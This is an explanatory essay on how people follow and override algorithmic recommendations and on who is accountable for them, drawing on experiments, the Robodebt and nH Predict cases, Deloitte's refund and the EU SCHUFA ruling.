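Modelling the response means estimating how outcomes change with the prediction and allowing for that change. In the first video example, the prediction rose by 10 and then by 5. Hardt shows that the ratio of successive changes gives the multiplier, here 0.5, so the website can calculate the stable prediction as 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 after only two rounds of retraining. The method works only if conditions stay the same between rounds. If viewers' tastes change, the ratio will reflect both that change and the model's influence.

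A company that buys homes has to estimate what a home is worth given that its owner accepts the offer. Past purchases help, but to learn how acceptance depends on price, the company may need to vary its offers at random, which means overpaying for some homes and losing others. The better estimate will usually lead to lower offers and therefore fewer purchases. A lender worried about applicants who adapt to its score can instead drop facts that are easy to change, but it loses the information those facts gave about honest applicants.

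Limiting volume requires the least knowledge. A company can cap its purchases until it has resold enough homes to check its prices. This limits the loss but doesn't improve the predictions, and it slows growth and leaves fewer results to learn from. Slower growth would have been a serious problem for Zillow, because it had told investors that home buying would become consistently profitable only at scale.

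## How employees follow and override recommendations

Zillow's purchasing managers allegedly raised the prices that its algorithm proposed. Many organisations let employees change or reject recommendations, hoping they will catch the software's mistakes. Employees show appropriate reliance when they accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Accepting incorrect advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is called under-reliance.

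No employee perfectly follows the correct advice and overrides the wrong advice, because they have to decide before knowing which is which. If a system recommends holding an invoice with a 34% chance of fraud, a clerk who holds it has followed sound advice even if the supplier turns out to be honest. Judging an employee's reliance on advice over many cases is therefore fairer than judging it by one bad outcome.

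### Corrections and new mistakes

Suppose a system recommends whether to pay or hold each of 100 invoices. An employee reviews every recommendation, corrects half of the wrong ones and reverses a tenth of the right ones.

| Right recommendations | Wrong ones corrected | Right ones reversed | Right decisions after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 | 15 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 78 |
| 80 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 82 |
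| 90 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 86 |

The employee is equally skilled in every row, yet the review improves the two weaker systems and makes the best one worse. Review raises accuracy only when the employee corrects more wrong recommendations than they reverse right ones. If the system is right with probability p, and the employee rejects a share d of its wrong recommendations and a share f of its right ones, this requires

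d/f > p/(1 − p).

If a system is right 80% of the time, an employee must be more than four times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one for most of their rejections to be correct. This threshold rises to nine times at 90% accuracy and 99 times at 99%.

Overrides can save money even when they lower accuracy. Suppose the five corrections in the last row all stopped fraudulent invoices that the system had recommended paying, and the nine reversals all held up honest ones. If a missed fraud costs $950 and a needless review costs $50, the employee saved $4,750 and wasted $450. Overriding well is harder when there are more than two options, because rejecting a wrong recommendation helps only if the replacement is better.

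### Combinations of people and AI in experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI performed separately and together. The meta-analysis expresses the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation of the results, so that results from tests with different scoring can be compared.

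| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but not better than whichever of the two did best alone. A vendor could truthfully advertise the first result to a customer who would get better results by letting the software decide alone. Compared with the better of the two, the difference was −0.27 for tasks in which people chose between set options, as they do in most decisions that advisory systems support. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19, though this could be chance.

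In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. One research team used the same set-up for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the combination 69%. For every 100 reviews, people overrode four more right answers than wrong ones. On bird photographs, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

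The comparison with the better of the two is demanding, because an organisation may not know in advance which one is better, and picking the higher of two measured scores slightly overstates the winner's performance, for the same reason as the optimiser's curse. Results also varied greatly between experiments, and most of the systems predate the current language models. But if software has since overtaken people on more tasks, more workplaces now resemble the last row of the table.

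Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Their reanalysis, first posted in December 2025, covers the same 74 papers. The typical study had one session and no practice, and the median number of cases was 30. Only ten papers included feedback on whether participants' answers were right.

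With feedback, the average effect of combining people and AI, compared with the better of the two alone, was 0.12. Without feedback it was −0.17, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, which was associated with a loss of 0.31 without feedback and a gain of 0.30 with it, although the estimate of the gain is uncertain and rests on only 24 effect sizes. One plausible reason is that people who never learn the outcome can't tell a good explanation from a merely persuasive one. No study in the set varied feedback at random, so Berger and colleagues don't claim that feedback caused the gains, but they treat their result as a reason to run experiments that do vary it at random.

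### Newer systems

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a language-model assistant at Alibaba in January and February 2024. The trial covered 5,940 customer service agents with less than a year in the job. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, and agents could send the text, edit it or ignore it. They used a suggestion in only 21.5% of chats. About 18% of agents with access never used the assistant, and 6% used it in every chat.

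Access to the assistant reduced the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. But customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days, so the assistant did not resolve more problems. Among the fifth of agents with the best earlier ratings, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose. These agents were handling several chats at once, and those who used the assistant spent longer away from each customer, so poor advice is not the only possible cause of the decline.

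Employees may also check the organisation's advice with their own chatbot. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) describes a forecasting game in which 69 participants saw one recommendation labelled as the firm's AI and another labelled as a personal assistant. Participants combined the two but gave about a third of the weight to their own first guess. A firm that recorded only its own system's advice would miss part of what influenced those decisions.

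### Prices, boxes and job applications

In 2010, the fashion retailer Zara gave its pricing managers a system that recommended markdowns during clearance sales. A pilot two years earlier had raised revenue by almost 6%, but managers often ignored the advice once the system was in general use. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) investigates why, using data from seven sales campaigns.

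Managers had previously set prices by looking at how long the stock would last, and many continued to do so, although the system was designed to maximise revenue. In countries where Zara owned the stores, managers were 2.3% more likely to depart from the recommended price for each extra week needed to clear the stock, and 6.8% more likely for each extra price they had to set. Franchise managers showed a weak tendency to follow the recommendations more when they had more prices to set.

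Zara then showed managers the revenue measure that the system was maximising, but this had no significant effect on adherence. After Zara added a reference point to help managers interpret the measure, adherence at franchises rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4%. This estimate compares changes over time between groups of managers, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

Overriding recommendations sometimes lowers profits. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a retailer of replacement car parts. Merchants there overrode the software 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.8%, according to the summary in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022). Overrides raised profitability for products with growing sales, where the software had little history to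 learn from, but lowered it for products in decline.

*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that warehouse workers at Alibaba departed from their packing instructions on 5.8% of packages. The paper distinguishes information deviations, in which the worker has information the algorithm lacks, from complexity deviations, in which the worker avoids a difficult packing job. For example, the algorithm didn't account for items that fold, so workers could fit those orders into smaller boxes than it recommended. Other workers switched to larger boxes, perhaps to save effort. A manager who required workers to follow every instruction would prevent the useful deviations as well as the harmful ones.

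Under-reliance and over-reliance can both appear in one experiment. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each by the applicants' mathematical ability, which a standard test had already measured. Each recruiter was randomly assigned either no tool or one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always. The instructions stated the tool's accuracy, and recruiters received feedback on the first 12 applications. The main results cover the other 32.

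| Tool | Tool's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Change in time per application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 72.3% | |
| Weaker | 75% | 75.4% | 10 seconds longer |
| Stronger | 85% | 74.4% | 1 second shorter |
| Near-perfect | Over 99% | 84.8% | 1 second shorter |

Dell'Acqua concludes that a tool can be so good that people stop paying attention, and that a worse one may produce better joint results. The evidence for this is weak. The one-point difference in results between recruiters with the stronger tool and those with the weaker one could easily be chance (p = 0.52), and it approaches significance only on a scale that includes recruiters' confidence in each decision. The difference in time between the two groups is much clearer, but recruiters with the stronger tool spent about as long on each application as those with no tool.

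Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters would have reached about 85% accuracy by accepting everything the stronger tool recommended. Instead, they overrode about 11 more correct recommendations than wrong ones in every 100. Recruiters with the near-perfect tool lost about 14 points by overriding it, even after reading that it was almost never wrong. Collins also notes that the instructions described the stronger tool more favourably and mentioned "a few" mistakes instead of "some", so the wording could have caused part of the difference in behaviour.

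### Why people trust software too little or too much

Algorithm aversion is a tendency to prefer human judgement to an algorithm's, even when the algorithm is more accurate. In a series of experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. The laboratory evidence that this happens is good, but it doesn't support a general rule, because in other experiments people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's. Field data on overrides are harder to interpret, because employees may override a recommendation out of habit, as Zara's managers may have done, or because they know better, as Alibaba's packers sometimes did.

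Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a decision-maker learns whether the machine was right only if they act. A doctor who overrules a recommended biopsy, for instance, never learns what it would have shown. Under some conditions, even a sensible decision-maker with no prejudice against algorithms may keep overruling a good machine indefinitely.

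Automation bias can lead an employee to miss a problem because the software raised no alert, or to act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites reviews from 2010 and 2012 that found both effects, and a 2023 study in which wrong AI output caused radiologists to make wrong diagnoses in cases they would otherwise have got right. Automation bias is the best supported of the explanations here, because an experimenter can supply wrong advice and count how many people follow it. It is less certain how often this happens in ordinary work. Qi and Wang also present a mathematical model in which workers who overrate an AI reduce their own effort so much that a better AI lowers total output, but they have not tested it on real workers.

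Alert fatigue is a decline in attention after too many warnings, especially false ones. A likely example is that staff at one health system left most sepsis alerts unacknowledged. But low response rates alone are weak evidence of fatigue. If 24 of every 25 alerts are false, a nurse who ignores most of them may be using their time sensibly. To show fatigue, a study has to find that the same person responds less to equally good alerts after seeing many of them.

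Loss of skill is a different problem, because it appears only when the software is absent or wrong. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, suggest measuring it by taking the software away. Suppose doctors who have never had a diagnostic tool are right in 80% of cases, and those using it for the first time are right in 88%. After a year of use, they are right in 85% with the tool and 76% without it. The habituation effect, which is the change in accuracy with the tool, is then −3 percentage points. The change without it, which Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect, is −4 points.

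A trial that only compares doctors with and without the tool after a year would show a five-point gain but not the loss of skill. To separate these effects, researchers need some participants to start using the tool at different times and others to stop. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt at all with behaviour that changes over repeated use. The evidence on lost skill is therefore the weakest of the four, although the risk is plausible wherever people rarely practise the task on their own.

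### Designing for employees who don't always comply

Most optimisers choose the best plan assuming that people will follow it in full. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that this can produce worse results than giving no advice. In one of their examples, a system recommends two steps in a row, such as a new treatment and then the right aftercare. Without advice, the doctor would use the old treatment, but would choose the wrong aftercare for a patient already on the new one. If the doctor follows only the first recommendation, the patient gets the new treatment with the wrong aftercare, which can be worse than the old treatment.

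| What happens | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Old treatment | 50 |
| New treatment, right aftercare | 55 |
| New treatment, wrong aftercare | −45 |

A doctor who follows each recommendation with a probability of one half gives half the patients the old treatment. The other half get the new treatment, split equally between right and wrong aftercare. The average value is 0.5 × 50 + 0.25 × 55 + 0.25 × (−45) = 27.5, compared with 50 under the old practice. The advice improves on the old practice only if the doctor follows each recommendation more than 95% of the time.

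An adherence-aware system replaces its ideal policy with the mixture that people will actually carry out:

actual policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × usual practice,

where θ is the share of recommendations that people follow. It then searches for the recommendation that makes this mixture work best. In the example it would recommend the old treatment until adherence was high enough. It can always recommend the usual practice, so if its estimates are right, it never does worse than that practice. In reality, θ may differ between doctors and change over time. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet extend the method to some of these cases but have tested it only in numerical experiments.

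Alibaba tested a warehouse algorithm that predicted which packing instructions workers were likely to override and changed the recommended box for those orders. Sun and colleagues randomly assigned orders to the new or the old algorithm. For the targeted packages, the new algorithm reduced the rate at which workers switched to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8% and cut average packing time by 4.5%.

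An organisation can also send only some cases to people. In the earlier example with 90 right recommendations, suppose the system marks 18 invoices as doubtful, including eight of its ten mistakes. An employee who reviews only those 18 corrects four mistakes and reverses one right recommendation, which leaves 93 right decisions, compared with 86 when all 100 were reviewed. The organisation still needs random checks to find the two mistakes among the unmarked invoices. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the work in advance, and the average gain could be due to chance.

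A company can choose which overrides to accept instead of choosing which cases people see. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran a field experiment on 32,000 products in 12 countries, in which software blocked some of the price changes that employees proposed. It blocked only those that a model predicted would do worse than other human changes, and this produced a statistically significant gain on average. The result doesn't show that the company should block every change.

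To find out which overrides are worth keeping, an organisation needs to track them, as Meehl proposed for exceptions, by recording the original advice, the final decision, the employee's reason and the outcome. A short list of reasons, such as "customer has called" or "item folds", is easier to analyse than free text, though busy employees may just pick the first one. If overrides made for a particular reason keep leading to better results, the builders can add the fact behind it to the model, and the organisation can stop accepting reasons that keep leading to worse results. The record still lacks the outcome of the option the employee rejected, so a firm that wants a reliable comparison has to decide some disputed cases at random, as in the pricing experiment.

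Feedback should help employees learn when the system is wrong, if outcomes arrive soon enough. When outcomes take a year, as with loans, a lender can train staff on old cases and show them after each one what the system recommended and whether the borrower repaid. Berger and colleagues analysed case-by-case data from three studies and found that people learned to follow a better AI only when they received informative signals. Training cases also need a realistic share of errors, because staff will learn to reject far too many recommendations if half of those they practise on are wrong.

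### Whether human review makes a system safe

Organisations often respond to concerns about a system by promising that a person reviews its recommendations. Review can help because a person may know something the database leaves out, such as a patient's allergy, and can stop an absurd action that nobody tested for. The bird experiment shows that review can produce large gains when the reviewers are good at the task.

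Review leaves many errors in place and adds others. Consider 10,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the wrong ones and reverses one in a hundred of the right ones leaves 50 of the original errors and creates 99 new ones, for a total of 149. This may still be worthwhile if the original errors were dangerous and the new ones merely waste time. If both kinds do equal harm, the organisation has paid for a review that makes its service less safe.

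Reviewing is also dull when the software is good. A person who checks 50 recommendations a day from this system will encounter one error every two days on average. Qi and Wang cite an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, which concludes that paying people to stay vigilant becomes harder as AI becomes more reliable. A reviewer who has two minutes per case, sees only the data the model used and needs a manager's permission to disagree is unlikely to catch many errors. Such a reviewer may satisfy a legal requirement for human involvement, or take the blame afterwards, without making anyone safer.

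A hospital or bank can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones and withdrawing any the reviewers miss before they cause harm. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 72%. The organisation should also count how often reviewers override correct recommendations. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and staff who know about the test may be unusually alert, so the detection rate for real errors is probably lower.

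## Who answers for a recommendation inside and between organisations

When a reviewer misses a wrong recommendation, somebody has to explain the result to the customer, patient or claimant it harmed. The reviewer is the easiest person to find, but may not have chosen the software, set its threshold or had time to check its advice.

### An actor, a forum and consequences

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or a company, and the forum it must answer to, such as a manager, a court or a parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. These can be formal penalties or informal ones, such as bad publicity that ends a career. A vendor that publishes its model's accuracy on its website is transparent, but that alone doesn't make it accountable,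 because no particular forum can question it about the figures.

Accountability in this sense differs from causing harm, from blame and from legal liability. Suppose the company with the invoice checker pays a fraudulent invoice because a data supplier delivered an out-of-date list of bank accounts. The data supplier caused the error. Colleagues may blame the clerk who approved the payment. The software vendor may have to cover the loss under its contract. But the finance director, who chose to rely on the system, must explain the payment to the board.

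The next table applies Bovens's definition to the people and firms behind a typical system. The model owner is the employee the organisation puts in charge of that system.

| Actor | What the actor controls | Who can demand an explanation | Possible consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor | The model's design and test evidence | Customers, regulators | Refund, lost contract |
| Data supplier | Whether the records are correct and current | The vendor or deployer that buys them | Lost contract |
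| Deploying executive | Whether to use the system, and for what | Board, minister, regulator | Dismissal |
| Model owner | Thresholds, monitoring, switching off | Executive, internal auditors | Removal from the role |
| Front-line employee | One case at a time, if overrides are allowed | Manager, customer, professional body | Discipline |

A patient or borrower usually meets only the employee in the last row. They have no contract with the vendor and may not know its name.

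A forum that can't tell who did what can proceed in several ways. Bovens writes that courts often hold the whole organisation to account, so they don't have to identify the individuals responsible. A parliament may start with the minister and leave the minister to question the officials below. Bovens considers it fairer to judge people by what each contributed, but this requires the most evidence.

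### Many hands, learning systems and moral crumple zones

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of finding the responsible person in a large organisation. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Many people and firms contribute to a program, and harm can result from a combination of parts that each looked acceptable. Nissenbaum added that people treat bugs as inevitable, blame the computer, and let software firms claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them.

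If a patient died after a nurse ignored a sepsis alert, the vendor could blame the hospital committee that set the alert threshold. The committee could blame the nurse, who could reply that nearly all the earlier alerts had been false. Even if all three were right, the family would still have no explanation for the death.

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly answer for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. He reasoned that a learning machine's behaviour depends on the data it encounters, so its manufacturer and operator may both lack enough control, and nobody may be responsible for some of its actions.

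An organisation that chooses to use an AI system still seems accountable for its recommendations, even when it can't predict them. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether a responsibility gap arises depends on human choices, not on how complex the technology is. A bank's executives answer for its lending even though they can't predict which borrowers will default. Similarly, an executive who can't explain one score can still explain what tests the system passed, why its error rate seemed acceptable and who was watching it. Most of the models in earlier sections also stay fixed between updates, so an organisation can test them before use. But an executive who is accountable for a bad result may not deserve blame for it if they tested carefully and were unlucky.

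Madeleine Clare Elish described a different failure in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a person with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, she argued, public accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes over the ways automation had limited what they could see and do. A reviewer with two minutes per case is in a similar position, though these two accidents can't show how often this happens in offices.

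### Answering without deciding

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 US workers who used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. The doctors made the final decisions and answered for them. At the banks, software approved or refused the loans, but staff had to tell the customers. One loan officer saw two customers in very similar situations get opposite results and could only apologise. Two branch managers wanted to make allowances for bankruptcies that followed medical problems or natural disasters, but the software gave them few ways to do so.

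Lee and colleagues call this mismatch "accountability-authority asymmetry". It also appeared where employees could formally disagree. A recruiting director said that colleagues usually followed the AI's recommendation, and that choosing anything else "feels like the decision that needs defending". The study's small sample can't show how common these arrangements are. Having to explain a refusal is also less serious than being punished for a wrong one. Still, some remedies would take little effort. A bank could tell its staff which facts led to a refusal and what change would reverse it, and let them send unusual cases to someone with authority to decide.

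Executives can have the opposite problem, with full authority but too little information. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) uses the term "qualification attrition" for the way warnings get lost as information moves up an organisation. Suppose an analyst writes that a plan saves money only if deliveries take less than two weeks. A language model shortens this to "the plan is expected to save money", a manager copies the sentence into a briefing, and an executive approves the plan. Nobody has made a glaring mistake, but the executive now answers for a condition they never saw. Hill hasn't tested this theory on real decisions.

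### Robodebt

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt tried to recover supposed overpayments of social security. It used fixed rules rather than a learned model, so officials could not argue that the software had learned to do something unexpected.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the software took a person's annual pay from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to show that they had not under-reported. If they failed, the government demanded money back.

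Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The software spreads the annual total of A$26,000 evenly across the year, which gives earnings of A$1,000 in every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, it calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all, even though the person owes nothing.

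Officials had previously used averaging only when a compliance officer had looked for better evidence and not found enough. The new scheme dropped that search and left people to find their own evidence, going back as far as 2010–11. According to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026), the government recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people. One of them, Felicity de Somerville, lost A$11,500 from a bank account without warning.

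The Department of Human Services designed and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy and had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. The proposal that a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. In 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The scheme continued until after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging were unlawful. The government later cancelled the debts based on averaging and promised to repay the money.

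A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme had broken social security law and often produced wrong results. In a sealed chapter, it referred six people to the anti-corruption commission, which published its conclusions in March 2026.

| Person and role | Royal Commission | Anti-corruption commission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mark Withnell, general manager at Human Services | Knew of the averaging and the legal problem but did not ensure that Cabinet was told | Corrupt conduct, for deliberately misleading officials at Social Services |
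| Serena Wilson, senior official at Social Services | Knowingly took part in misleading the Ombudsman | Corrupt conduct, for deliberately misleading the Ombudsman |
| Catherine Halbert, senior official at Social Services | Knowingly took part in misleading the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel at Human Services | Dishonestly withheld legal advice in 2017 and overstated the scheme's legal basis in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
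| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Knowingly involved in misleading Cabinet, and acted to keep the unlawfulness from the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, minister for social services and later prime minister | Asked whether he knew the proposal was misleading or dishonestly failed to inquire | No corrupt conduct |

The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. It explains that prosecutors can't use the evidence the two gave to its investigation, and that the remaining evidence would not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The commission got the officials' explanations partly under this exclusion rule, which weakened the consequences. Both officials had already retired.

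The two inquiries differed most clearly over Morrison. The anti-corruption commission accepted that he had relied on his department, whose proposal was one of 51 he took to Cabinet that year. The committee met for hours at a time over six to eight weeks and worked mainly from summaries. Hill's theory fits this part of the case well, because an early briefing to the minister included a warning that the plan might need new legislation, and the final proposal left that warning out. The theory doesn't fit the whole case, because the commission found that Withnell had misled colleagues on purpose.

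The anti-corruption commission agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of "serious maladministration", but held that maladministration is often not corruption. It thought that competent independent legal advice would very likely have prevented the scheme in the form it took. The commission had first decided in 2024 to take no action, but reconsidered after an inspector found that its commissioner had mismanaged a conflict of interest.

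Some consequences of robodebt are still to come. *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* (AAP News, September 2026) reports a planned law to exempt compensation for about 125,000 people from tax. *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026) describes a member of parliament's bill to require transparency, human oversight and rights of review for automated government decisions. *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* (Neilson, 2026) reports a staff member's allegation that Services Australia, formerly Human Services, mistreated her for taking part in the Royal Commission. If that is true, other employees have a reason not to help the next inquiry.

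### nH Predict

nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built it, and the insurer UnitedHealthcare used it for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public health insurance for older Americans.

The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Potter (2026) summarises their complaint in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family paid for nearly a year more. The plaintiffs allege that the company used an AI tool, nH Predict, to override doctors and end care too early.

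They also allege that about 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, the source of the widely repeated claim that the tool has a 90% error rate. But by their own account, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, of 10,000 patients refused care, 20 would appeal and 18 would win. Those 18 may have had unusually strong cases, so we can't infer from them how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong.

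The allegation about staff may matter more for accountability. Potter, a critic of the industry, cites press reports of internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. Staff who missed it reportedly risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, it left staff almost no room for judgement, whereas an average over many patients would allow exceptions that balanced out. No court has made a finding on this allegation.

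Optum, UnitedHealth's health services business, disputes the allegations. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, Optum says that nH Predict supports care and does not settle claims, and that qualified physicians decide what care is medically necessary under federal guidance. A physician might sign every refusal and still have little freedom to disagree, so the formal procedure alone can't resolve the dispute.

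In 2025 the court dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith to continue. UnitedHealthcare had promised in its policies that clinical staff and physicians would make claim decisions. The surviving claims therefore depend on who made those decisions, so the families could succeed without proving that nH Predict's estimates were inaccurate.

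On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealthcare to hand over a wide range of documents, some from as early as January 2017. They include its analyses of nH Predict, the savings it expected, the membership of its AI review board, and the performance reviews and pay of the care coordinators and medical directors who worked on these claims. Such records could show whether employees were penalised for disagreeing with the tool's estimates. The company objected to producing records from before July 2019, when it began using the tool. The judge wanted them as a baseline, citing a Senate report that the company's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it adopted naviHealth and nH Predict. That increase doesn't prove that the tool caused the refusals or that they were wrong.

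The case was still under way in late September 2026, and the court had not ruled on whether the allegations were true. Humana, another naviHealth customer, faces a similar suit. Cigna faces a suit over a different system, which allegedly let its doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one claim a second.

### Deloitte Australia's refund

One firm can hold another accountable more quickly when a contract names both. In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that Deloitte Australia would refund part of its fee, about A$440,000, for a government report on software that automatically penalises jobseekers. The report cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a revised version that it had used a language model.

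Deloitte had signed the contract and delivered the report, so it answered for the references, and nobody held the model accountable. This supports the objection to Matthias, at least where a firm sells its advice under its own name. But an outside academic, Chris Rudge, found the errors after the department had accepted and published the report. The department said the recommendations had not changed, and Deloitte refunded only the last instalment of its fee. Clients may need a larger penalty to deter careless work.

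### Making accountability workable

An organisation should name one owner for each system and give that person the power to switch it off. Without that power, the owner may simply become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures they could not stop. The earlier survey of hospitals found that several bodies often share the job of evaluating models. This can help to spot problems, but one person still has to act on what they find. The owner also needs a deputy, and should not have a bonus tied to the savings the system is supposed to produce.

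Besides the details needed to judge overrides, decision records should include the model version, the data it used, any warnings in their original words, and the signature of whoever accepted the risk. The anti-corruption commission suggested something similar for Cabinet proposals like Robodebt, with a written legal opinion attached to each. Missing records make later judgements much harder. The Royal Commission had found that Campbell told a PwC consultant not to deliver a written report on the scheme. When investigators asked PwC for any record of such an instruction, none of the eight documents it produced mentioned one, which doesn't settle whether anyone gave it.

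The contract has to give the deployer access to the vendor's evidence, because the deployer can't explain the system's recommendations without it. The deployer needs test results for organisations like its own, notice before the model changes, and the relevant logs when something goes wrong. A small clinic may lack the bargaining power to get all this. Before relying on the system, it can still run it on its own cases without acting on the recommendations, and refuse to buy if the vendor won't allow that.

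People also need a way to appeal to someone who can change the decision, and the reasons for the decision so that they know what to dispute. Even a good appeals process leaves most errors uncorrected if few people use it. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. About 12% of those refusals led to an appeal, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. An insurer could also review a random sample of the refusals that nobody challenged. If it reversed 30 out of 200, it could expect about 1,500 mistakes in every 10,000 such refusals and could start looking for them without waiting for patients to complain.

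## Legal duties and liability

Insurers usually have no legal duty to check refusals that nobody has challenged. The law on advisory systems mostly protects individuals in decisions about things like credit, jobs and benefits. It applies much less to software that orders a shop's stock or checks a company's invoices, and a firm that loses money on that kind of advice mainly has to rely on its contract.

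### When a score counts as the decision

When a bank relies on a credit agency's score, each can argue that the other made the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

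In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided how this applies to credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The regional data protection regulator rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a German court, which referred the question to the CJEU.

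The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low, so SCHUFA's score affected the applicant significantly even though the bank made the refusal. The judges wanted applicants to be able to get an explanation of the score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally lacks the information to do so. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the CJEU left the German court to establish whether the score had played a determining role in this refusal and whether one of the exceptions applied.

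The ruling gives no figure for "strongly". Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores and another refuses 55. The same score would count as a decision at the first bank but probably not at the second, even though the agency calculates it the same way for both. The agency therefore has to find out how its customers use its scores in order to know its duties.

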